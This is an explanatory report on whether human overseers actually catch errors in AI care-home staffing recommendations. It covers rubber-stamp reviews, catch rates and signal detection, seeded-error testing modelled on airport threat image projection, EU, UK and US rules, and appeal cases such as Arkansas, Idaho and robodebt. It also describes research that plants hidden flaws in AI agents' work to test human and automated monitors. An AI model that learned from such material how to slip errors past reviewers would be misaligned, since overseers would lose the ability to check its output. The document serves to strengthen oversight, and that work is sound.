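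The nurse can also change her mind. Suppose the carer upstairs did not answer the phone, and the nurse entered "3" because the handover sheet said the woman was back. The next screen shows that the hospital has postponed the woman's discharge until tomorrow. The nurse rings the ward to confirm, accepts the software's recommendation of two carers and writes "room 14 still in hospital, ward confirmed 4.35 p.m.". The record shows that she had a good reason to follow the software.

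### Signs that the review has become a formality

Staff can complete every step of this design without thinking. A manager or inspector can look for the signs in the log.

Reviews that last a few seconds are the most obvious sign that a reviewer isn't checking the AI's recommendations, but average times can hide them. If a nurse does 12 shift reviews in 48 minutes, the average is four minutes, but she may have spent 12 seconds on each of ten reviews and left the other two open for 23 minutes each while she gave out medicines. The EDPS checklist recommends measuring average reaction time, and a care home should also list the individual times. A cluster of approvals at the end of a shift suggests that someone approved them just to clear the screen. A single fast review proves little, since the nurse may have just come from the resident's room.

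Copied reasons are also easy to find. The 12 shift reviews produce about 360 reasons a month, and if 300 of them read "no concerns", reviewers are rarely using the field to record evidence. Other reasons may vary in wording but never mention anything that happened that day. To find these, the manager can take five reasons and check whether each would make sense for a different resident.

First judgements can also become a formality. If they match the software's answer almost every time, staff may be reading that answer on another screen before they open the review, and the two should match less often on days when that screen is down. If the nurse enters three carers every night regardless of what has happened, she is entering the usual number just to see the recommendation. A second reviewer who always agrees within a minute has probably asked her colleague what to write.

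The manager should check the workload before blaming anyone. If the short reviews all come from evenings when two carers were off sick, reminding the nurse to write better reasons will only add to her work. The home would do better to move the reviews to a quieter hour, or to leave the existing care in place that evening and review fewer recommendations properly.

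## Testing whether overseers catch the system's errors

A manager cannot tell from a log, even one full of careful reviews, how many errors the reviewers missed, because reviewers record only the errors they notice. To find out, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong and check what the reviewers did with them.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to assess oversight under the EU's AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist to see whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. A checklist costs little, but the example home could meet every item on it while its overseers still missed most errors.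 A test measures directly whether overseers catch errors, but it takes time and skills that a small provider may lack. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using a checklist and adding a test where the checklist result is unclear.

### Catch rate and false override rate

A test has to measure both the share of wrong recommendations that overseers correct (the catch rate) and the share of right recommendations that they replace (the false override rate).

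The share of errors caught and the share of good advice wrongly rejected are of little use separately, because a nurse can score perfectly on the first by rejecting everything and on the second by accepting everything. Overall accuracy is no better as a measure. In the example home, a nurse who accepts everything is right 98% of the time but catches no errors.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to judgements from imperfect evidence. For example, a nurse might give each recommendation a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and override anything above 60. Wrong recommendations tend to score higher, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Her sensitivity is how far apart the two groups' scores lie. Her response bias is her general readiness to object, which depends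 on where she sets the cut-off. If her manager tells her to be more careful and she lowers the cut-off to 40, she will catch more errors and reject more good recommendations, but she will be no better at telling the two apart. Plain accuracy mixes sensitivity with response bias (OECS, an online encyclopaedia of cognitive science).

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

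Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer objects to right and wrong recommendations equally often.

In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and experts then checked the assessments. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. The table applies these rates to the example home and compares them with those of two hypothetical teams.

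| | Catch rate | False override rate | d′ | Errors caught per day, out of 4 | Right recommendations rejected per day, out of 196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates from *EduPanel* | 44% | 10% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 20 |
| Same sensitivity, readier to object | 73% | 30% | 1.1 | 2.9 | 59 |
| Higher sensitivity | 73% | 10% | 1.9 | 2.9 | 20 |

The two hypothetical teams have the same catch rate, but the team that is readier to object rejects 39 more good recommendations a day. A manager who looked only at the catch rate would miss this difference.

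The experts in *EduPanel* only had to say that they disagreed. A nurse who doubts a recommendation but accepts it anyway has not caught the error, so a care home should score nurses on what they finally do. The experts also caught more false positives (51%) than false negatives (40%). If nurses are similar, they may find it easier to question something the software wrongly reports than to notice something it has left out, so a test should include both kinds of error.

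Signal detection can also measure whether overseers notice unfair outputs, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker note that the tester must first choose a standard of fairness. Giving a resident one check a night may look reasonable until somebody notices that residents who speak little English regularly get fewer checks than others with the same needs.

### What an override rate can prove

Most managers can count overrides but do not know how often the software is wrong. If they know both, they can put a limit on the catch rate. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong and staff override 1%. Even if every override corrects a real error, staff have caught at most half of the errors. In general:

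catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

share of errors missed ≥ 1 − (override rate ÷ error rate)

The true catch rate is lower if some overrides are mistaken. If only 60% of the overrides in this example correct an error, staff catch 30% of errors. When staff override at least as many outputs as the software gets wrong, the formula doesn't narrow down the catch rate, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

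An override rate limits the share of errors that overseers could have caught, but that limit depends on how often the system is wrong. Polish job centre staff changed 0.58% of profiles, so they could have caught at most 12% of errors if the tool was wrong 5% of the time, but all of them if it was wrong 0.5% of the time.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software that AI models build and test, recommends comparing the operator's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing its output. That conclusion is fair only after the operator has handled enough cases. At a 2% error rate, a nurse has to review 149 recommendations before the chance that all of them were right falls below 5%.

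### Rechecking a random sample

To estimate the error rate, a home needs people to judge a random sample of recommendations without seeing what the software or the first reviewer decided. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for AI companies, which would record the defects in randomly selected outputs, how serious each was, and whether someone found it during review, afterwards, or once the output was in use. The sample has to be random because a home that rechecks only overridden recommendations learns how many overrides were justified but misses the errors that staff accepted.

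If the example home finds 11 errors in its monthly sample of 540 less dangerous recommendations, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. If staff override 1% of these recommendations, they miss at least half of the errors on the best estimate, but if the true error rate is 1.1%, they may miss only about one in ten. After three months at the same rate, the interval narrows to about 1.5% to 2.8%, and the home can be more confident that staff miss at least three in ten errors.

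People who recheck recommendations also make mistakes, and this matters a great deal when the system's errors are rare. If reviewers wrongly fault 1% of correct recommendations, a true error rate of 2% will look like about 3%, and about a third of the apparent errors will be the reviewers' mistakes. A second person should therefore check each apparent error without knowing the first reviewer's reasons.

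They should also judge by what staff could have known at the time, because a fall at 3 a.m. does not prove that the evening's staffing recommendation was wrong. Some recommendations may have no agreed right answer, a difficulty that Langer, Lazar and Baum expect in tests for fairness. The home can count these separately instead of forcing them into either group.

### Fake weapons in real bags

Real errors among the dangerous recommendations are so rare that the home would wait months for enough of them to run a test. Airports have the same problem with bombs. Many of them use threat image projection, in which software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. The software typically does this to 1% to 4% of bags (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). A screener who suspects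 a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projected image. If it was, she examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The system records each projected item as a hit or a miss. The extra targets also help to counter people's tendency to miss rare targets.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They measured the scores' reliability, which is the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than luck. With about 100 tests per screener, reliability reached 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 tests per screener, depending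 on the half-year. More tests were needed as the average score approached 90%, because screeners' scores differed less. The average may have risen because screeners improved or because they started to recognise the images.

The airport also hired people to try to smuggle real prohibited items through. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the projected images, the odds of finding the real item rose by almost half. But screeners found the real items only 79% of the time, less often than the projected ones, so a score on projected images can overstate how well a screener would find real ones. Part of the reason may be that some projected images look artificial. In earlier research, screeners at an international airport considered about a third of them unrealistic.

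The researchers could not calculate a false alarm rate because the system counted rejected bags without separating mistakes from bags that staff had stopped for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. They could measure how often screeners caught threats, but not how much of that came from skill at spotting threats and how much from readiness to stop a bag.

The method would be harder to use in a care home than in X-ray screening. A screener can see a gun in the image, but a recommendation of two carers for the night is wrong only because of something about the residents, which may not be on the screen. Whoever writes the seeded errors therefore has to know the residents. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large library of items that resemble the real threats, but a home cannot buy such a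 library because the errors have to be about its own residents.

Another problem is that a nurse might see only 15 seeded errors, while the average screener saw 345 projected items in six months. A carer might also act on a false instruction to skip a night check, whereas a projected gun disappears when the screener presses the button.

### Recent tests with AI

Researchers have begun to plant errors in AI agents' work to see whether people notice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or wrong in a way that produced no visible failure. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A care home should therefore not rely on asking staff whether they feel able to spot mistakes.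 When it plants errors to test them, some should look entirely normal, because an obvious error, such as a recommendation of no carers at all, would not show whether staff catch subtle ones.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the recorded steps of an agent that operates a computer. The participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A care home that measured only speed or staff opinion would have judged the display a success.

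Overseers can do better at catching an AI's own mistakes. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model, and reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented statements, in 6.5% of its responses. According to the paper, the cardiologists identified most of the hallucinations, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. Because the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, it would leave out any hallucinations they missed. They often described the hallucinations as mild, for example when the model had assumed a patient's sex.

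None of these experiments placed errors in a care home's live work. *From model failure to system harm* argues that safety depends on how closely clinicians' reliance on the AI matches its quality under realistic workload and error conditions. A home can create those conditions only by testing its own staff during an ordinary shift.

A test also has to cover errors in recommendations that nobody is due to review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies place deliberate flaws throughout their agents' work and count those that neither the automatic monitors nor the staff find. The paper does not report a trial of this method. Suppose reviewers at the example home catch 70% of the errors in the recommendations they review. They review all 20 dangerous recommendations and a tenth of the others, so they catch about 0.5 of the day's 4 errors, or 13%. The home could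 truthfully report a 70% catch rate only for the recommendations its staff review.

### Keeping seeded errors away from residents

The safest test uses old cases in a training copy of the software, where nothing nurses do can affect a resident. The nurses review past recommendations with some wrong ones mixed in. They will probably do better than on a normal night, because they know it is a test and have no call bells to answer. If they still catch only half of the errors, the home does not need a live test to know that their checks are unreliable.

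If they do well, the home can seed errors in live work, but only if accepting one changes nothing.

| What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The software changes the rota or care plan when a nurse accepts a seeded error | Keep seeded errors in a separate queue with no connection to the rota, the care plans or any AI agent, and try it first with an invented resident |
| The nurse passes the false instruction to a carer | Reveal the test as soon as she confirms her choice, then show her the real recommendation to review afresh |
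| The reveal fails and nobody notices | Have a senior nurse from outside the shift follow every test as it happens and phone the floor if anything goes wrong |
| A test delays urgent care | Never seed errors about the next few minutes, such as fall alerts or medicines due now, and stop all tests when the floor is short of staff |
| Someone relies on false information later | Change only the recommendation, never the facts in the resident's record, and delete it from any data the vendor uses to train its model |

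If the software cannot keep the seeded errors separate, the home should stay with old cases. In either test, six of the 20 dangerous recommendations concern the next few minutes, so they are unsuitable for seeding in live work. That leaves 14 a day. The home can test its response to fall alerts with a drill in which a staff member plays the resident.

Someone also has to record what each seeded error was meant to test, because otherwise a home could raise its catch rate just by writing easier errors. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) planted errors in simulated audit documents to test a monitoring method. Its testbed has 100 sets of documents with errors, covering five error types at four levels of difficulty, and 20 sets without errors. A file for each set lists the error, the fields it affects and how a checker should detect it. The example home could use three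 types of error: too little care, too much care, and advice based on out-of-date information. With five easy and five hard errors of each type, it would have 30.

### Deception and punishment

Seeding errors deceives staff, if only for a few minutes. The home should tell them beforehand that tests will happen, roughly how often, and what it will do with the results, but not when the next one is due. The airport's screeners also knew the system was monitoring them. The home should tell residents and families about the tests too, because the false recommendations will concern the residents' care.

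Open testing has its own risks. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system has confirmed that it contains no projected item. A nurse could make a similar mistake by dismissing a real error as a test. The home can tell staff to treat every recommendation as real until the software reveals that it was a test. Some nurses may also come to distrust good recommendations, so the home should measure the false override rate before testing starts and watch whether it rises.

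The home should not use the results to punish or reward anyone, because each nurse sees too few tests for a reliable score. If five nurses in the example home share three seeded errors a week, each sees about 31 a year. A nurse would need more than three years to reach the 100 tests that gave only moderate reliability at the airport. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who score below a threshold, but screeners see far more tests than nurses.

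Punishment would also distort the test results. A nurse who fears for her job can override anything unusual, which raises her catch rate without making her better at finding errors. Colleagues may also warn each other when they spot a test. The manager should therefore see results only for the whole team. Each nurse should see her own results immediately so she can learn from them.

### How many errors a test needs

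Suppose the nurses catch 21 of 30 seeded errors. The catch rate is 70%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 83%.

Showing that a team is very good takes more tests. For a home to claim with 95% confidence that its team catches more than 95% of errors, the team has to catch 59 out of 59. A team with a true catch rate of exactly 95% would manage this less than 5% of the time, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is 0.048. If the team misses one error, the same claim takes 93 tests in total. A home could claim a catch rate of more than 90% after 29 out of 29, or more than 80% after 14 out of 14.

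The table shows how long the example home would take to gather 30 or 59 errors at 14 suitable recommendations a day. Rechecking all 14 takes 1 hour 48 minutes a day, and each seeded error takes an assumed 30 minutes to prepare and supervise.

| Method | Time for 30 errors | Time for 59 errors | Staff hours (30 / 59) | Share of recommendations that are wrong during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
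| Recheck every recommendation and count real errors | 107 days | 211 days | 193 / 380 | 2% |
| Seed three errors a week | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 15 / 30 | 5% |
| Seed one error a day | 30 days | 59 days | 15 / 30 | 9% |

Seeding one error a day is fastest, but it makes errors more than four times as common as usual, so staff may be more alert during the test than they will be afterwards. Three a week is a reasonable compromise. Rechecking real recommendations is slow and expensive, but it avoids this problem and the risk that seeded errors are unlike the software's own mistakes. The home could do this for one month a year to see whether staff catch roughly the same share of real errors as seeded ones.

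These intervals also assume that the tests are independent. If one nurse accounts for six of the nine misses, the result is weaker evidence about the rest of the team, and the interval understates the uncertainty.

The home also needs the false override rate from the same period. It can get this by rechecking a random sample of recommendations and working out what share of the correct ones staff had overridden. A catch rate of 70% is weaker evidence that staff can spot errors if they also reject 40% of correct recommendations.

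### After a poor result

The home should decide what counts as a poor result before the test starts, because almost any figure can seem acceptable afterwards. If it set a minimum of 80% and the nurses caught 21 of 30 errors, the interval would include 80%, so the test would not prove that they fell short. But the home claims that its nurses provide effective oversight, so it has to show that they do, and this result would not. At a 2% error rate, the 14 recommendations a day would contain about 102 errors a year. The nurses would miss about 31 of them, or anywhere from 17 to 49 given the uncertainty.

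The manager can then go through the nine misses with the nurses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* divides monitoring into three requirements: the overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. If information from the hospital's phone call about a resident never reached the screen, the home has to fix how such information gets there. If the information was on the screen but the nurse spent only 12 seconds on the review, she probably needs more time or fewer reviews. If she read it and did not see why it mattered, training may help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends testing whether reviewers can find seeded faults unaided. A nurse who chooses three carers when she works from paper, but accepts the software's recommendation of two, knows enough to find the error but defers to the software.

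It is often best to start by changing the workload. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study of airport screeners in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on. In the example home, the nurse spends 48 minutes a day on reviews for the coming shift. Splitting these reviews into short sessions takes only some rearranging, although reviewing care recommendations may not tire people in the same way as watching X-ray images.

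The home then has to test again, and a small test may not detect an improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 90%, it needs about 62 seeded errors before the change and 62 after it. At three a week, each set takes about five months. A company with ten similar homes could pool their results and collect each set in just over two weeks. A single home may have to make the most obvious improvement and accept some uncertainty about how much it helped. It should repeat the test after a major software update or when much of the staff has changed, although Langer, Lazar and Baum note that there is no settled rule on how often to retest.

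If the catch rate stays low, the home should stop claiming that a person effectively oversees these recommendations. The EDPS calls oversight effective only if human involvement tangibly improves outcomes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening actual control. This may be worse than having no reviewer, because managers, families and inspectors will assume somebody is catching the errors.

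If the home withdraws the claim, it could switch off the recommendations that staff check badly and go back to planning those shifts itself. It could instead keep only the ones that add care, since wrongly accepting one of these usually does less harm. If it keeps the rest too, it should remove the word "oversight" from its policy and its contracts with families, and tell families that nurses look at the staffing recommendations but missed 9 of 30 errors in the home's own test.

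## Letting residents, inspectors and courts challenge the result

A family that learns the nurses missed 9 of 30 errors will want to check the next change in their mother's care themselves. They can do this only if the home tells them what changed and why, and somebody outside the home can get the change reversed. The law gives some people these rights and sets a minimum standard for the overseers inside the organisation. The amount of protection depends on the country, who pays for the care and sometimes whether the software counts as AI.

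### What the EU's AI Act asks of an overseer

The AI Act divides responsibility between a system's provider, usually the vendor, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. Most of their duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of that part of the Act, requires the vendor to build a system whose overseers can understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. The vendor must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak requirement, because awareness does little on its own. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on AI and still did worse with flawed advice. The Act requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, so a home that wants a second reviewer for discharges has to arrange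 one itself.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A nurse with ten hours of checks and no extra time could argue that she lacks support, but the article does not specify how long a review should take or what share of errors she should catch.

Other duties in Article 26 would help someone challenge a result. The deployer must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and tell staff before using one at work. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system's use and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a family that learns about a cut in night checks a year later, so a care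 home should keep records of dangerous recommendations until the time limit for a legal claim has passed, if data protection law allows.

### Which care systems count as high-risk, and from when

*Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the Act's high-risk uses. The list includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or revoke them. It also covers emergency triage of patients and systems that allocate tasks to workers according to their behaviour or personal traits.

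The European Commission has drafted guidelines with examples of how the list applies. It treats software that ranks people for a council's limited home-care hours as high-risk, even if a member of staff makes the final decision. But it excludes the handling of health insurance claims from the list's insurance entry, which covers only risk assessment and pricing. A private insurer in Europe that used a forecast like nH Predict to decide how many days to pay for could therefore be exempt from these duties. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, although national authorities are likely to follow them.

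| Use of an AI system | Probably high-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| A council ranks older people for home-care hours | Yes |
| A company assesses eligibility for care on a council's behalf | Yes |
| A private insurer checks claims for nursing-home care | No, on the Commission's draft reading |
| A rota program gives carers tasks according to their past behaviour | Yes |
| A private home forecasts how many carers it needs tonight | No, unless it also evaluates or profiles the carers |
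| A private home decides how often to check its own paying residents at night | Not clearly, though the rules for medical devices may apply |

Much of the example home's software might therefore fall outside the list, including software that could put a resident in hospital. The Act's introduction also excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A European copy of Australia's funding tool could fall outside the Act for that reason, even though the original determines how much care hundreds of thousands of people get.

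The European Union has also postponed the duties for high-risk AI, which were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some medical devices. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

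Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. A vendor that sells the first copy of a product before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but the regulation sets no final date for private users. A care company that buys a high-risk product in 2028 should therefore ask when the vendor first sold that model and, if the law does not impose the duties of Articles 14 and 26, write them into the contract.

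The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must still take steps to help staff understand AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement for trained overseers remains, but only for high-risk systems.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation. A person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or rights. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively. The right's start date is unclear. The postponement does not mention Article 86, which suggests that it has applied since August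 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply until December 2027, so someone who asks before then may be refused.

### Data protection law and scores that others rely on

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to both AI and fixed-rule systems. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a national law that protects the people affected. An organisation that relies instead on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data, which most care decisions use.

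The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

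The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores older people's needs for a council, if the council's staff nearly always follow the score. The court did not say how often staff would have to follow the score for the reasoning to apply. A council could measure how much its staff rely on the score by having them judge each case before they see it, as in the example home's reviews.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions about an individual, so a recommendation to put two carers on a care home floor instead of three probably falls outside it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make automated decisions easier to use for contracts, so the text may have changed since.

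In a second judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), the court said that a company must explain which of a person's data it used and how, in a form she can understand. A complex formula is not enough. Telling a resident that her "mobility index" is 0.62 would fail this test, while telling her "the software counted you as able to walk alone" would let her object that she can't.

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act allows more automated decisions but keeps tight restrictions on those that rely on health data. People can still ask for information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

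The Act leaves ministers, courts and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to decide much of what "meaningful" means, and the ICO has been revising its guidance to match. Under the ICO's established guidance on AI, reviewers must do more than make a token gesture. They need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and they should consider other relevant factors as well as the data the system used. An Australian assessor who is not allowed to change a funding level would fail this test, while the nurse who phones upstairs about the woman in room 14 would pass it.

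### American rules that require a clinician

US rules focus more on who may refuse care than on how the software works. Since January 2024, private Medicare plans, known as Medicare Advantage, have had to base decisions about whether care is necessary on the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal before the plan issues it. KFF Health News reported that this review requirement closed what one nursing-home social worker called "a big hole", since plans could previously use a doctor who knew little about the patient's condition. The reviewers still usually work for the insurer and do not examine the patient.

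In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare issued guidance applying the rule to forecasts. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing home, but it may not end payment based on that prediction alone. Someone must reassess the patient first. In April 2025, the agency decided not to adopt further rules on AI that it had proposed in November 2024.

Several states have passed similar laws for the insurers they regulate. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each such denial. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making an adverse decision, even in part. Federal law largely prevents states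 from regulating Medicare Advantage plans, so these laws do little for most of the older people whose nursing-home care nH Predict affects.

Clinicians can also satisfy a rule by signing without doing much clinical work. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that the insurer's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process covered low-cost tests and sped up payment. At 1.2 seconds each, a doctor could review the example home's 20 dangerous recommendations in 24 seconds, instead of the two hours the home sets aside.

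### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made without any human involvement, some required that a human be able to override the system, and others required meaningful human involvement. All of them depended on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively. Green concludes from research on automation bias and poor overrides that people usually cannot.

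His second argument is that the promise of oversight makes a faulty or controversial algorithm easier to adopt, because a government can point to the official who checks it. When the algorithm fails, that official takes the blame, becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker who similarly warned that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

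Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Oversight sometimes works. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, for example, were less likely to follow scores that a software fault had distorted. This is compatible with Green's argument, which is that each agency should find out whether its own overseers succeed. Few of the policies he studied required this.

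In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that a human overseer can serve purposes other than correcting errors. She can listen to the person affected, explain the result, slow the process down or keep it running when the machine fails. A resident may reasonably want to discuss her discharge with a human even if the human is no more accurate than the software. But the law has to specify which purpose the human serves, because someone hired to listen sympathetically may not have the training or power to change the result.

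In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are fallible and proposes designing institutions with that in mind. He borrows checks that democracies place on officials: reasons that others can examine, decisions by more than one person, limited terms and review by courts. This answers part of Green's objection because it adds people who oversee the overseers, but it also costs more.

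Green's proposal suits a national funding tool better than a bed sensor, because a 60-bed home could not run a public consultation before buying one. The vendor or a regulator could instead test oversight in a sample of homes and publish how often staff catch the tool's errors. Each home would then need only a small test to see whether its own staff do much worse.

Article 14's duty to keep overseers aware of their bias is the kind of rule he criticises, because a company can meet it by adding a slide to a training course. The duties to give overseers authority and support are more useful, because an inspector can check whether a nurse's override changed the rota.

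### How two American states cut home care

Until 2016, a nurse visited each disabled person in Arkansas's home-care programme and used her judgement to set their weekly hours. The state then replaced the nurses' discretion with an algorithm, without telling people how it worked. The algorithm used answers to a long questionnaire to sort people into groups with fixed hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, eat and use the toilet, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32 (Lecher, 2018, *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, The Verge).

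The assessor could not tell Dobbs why. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer who represented people in the programme, found that assessors could say little more than that the computer had set the hours. He had to go to court to get the algorithm before he could look for mistakes. One assessor had recorded that a man had no foot problems because his foot had been amputated. The software had also mishandled cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

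A state court temporarily stopped Arkansas from using the algorithm on the people who had sued, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that order in 2017. In May 2018 the lower court struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the state had not properly notified the public and invited comments before adopting it. The court did not decide how many hours of care anyone needed. Such a ruling can stop a harmful system quickly, but the state can bring back a similar formula after a proper consultation.

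Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. Stanley (2017), in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case*, interviewed Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union, who brought the case. People had contacted his office because their budgets had suddenly fallen by 20% or 30%. When he asked the state why, it refused to give him the formula and called it a trade secret. The state disclosed the formula, which was a spreadsheet, after a court ordered it to.

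Experts then found that the state had built the formula from past records after discarding about two-thirds of them because of errors and missing data. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the resulting budgets were so unreliable that they violated the constitutional right to due process, meaning fair treatment before the government takes something away. He ordered the state to correct the tool, test it regularly and give people better explanations. In a settlement the following year, the state agreed to develop a new method.

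Both systems used formulas that a lawyer could obtain and an expert could test. With a machine-learning model, the lawyer might get millions of numbers that don't show why it made its recommendation. She would need different evidence, such as how the model's errors vary between groups of people and how its output changes when one fact about her client changes. A home that buys such a model should require the vendor to provide this evidence on request.

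Both cases began only because people noticed that their own care had been cut. A Medicaid recipient whose hours drop from 56 to 32 can see the change, but a new applicant who is given 32 hours has no earlier figure for comparison and may never suspect a mistake.

### Robodebt and the case for a public monitor

Individual appeals can also succeed without correcting the system. Davy compares the aged-care funding tool with robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to people who had received welfare payments. Davy considers the comparison imperfect because no human was involved in individual robodebt cases, whereas an assessor still interviews each applicant for home care.

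The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The calculation gave her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, which produced a debt she did not owe. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

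Some people appealed, and in 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The people who won had their debts set aside. The tribunal did not publish his rulings, and the department did not challenge them but kept sending other people notices based on averaged income until 2019.

The 2023 *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. People would have a clear route to a review, and departments would explain in plain language how the automation works and make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The *Report* also recommended creating a body, or extending an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.

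The government accepted both, at least in principle, that November. But when it introduced the aged-care tool two years later, it had not published the detailed specifications. Davy argues that a system that determines whether someone can stay at home should be as open as the eligibility criteria and funding rules, which are already public.

Publishing a rule helps only if somebody with the time and skill examines it, so the Commission's second recommendation matters. A monitor could also collect appeal rulings from across the country and order a department to apply each one to everyone in the same position. Similarly, whenever a resident wins a challenge in a company with ten care homes, the head office could search all ten for similar cases and apply the result to them.

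### What appeal figures can and cannot show

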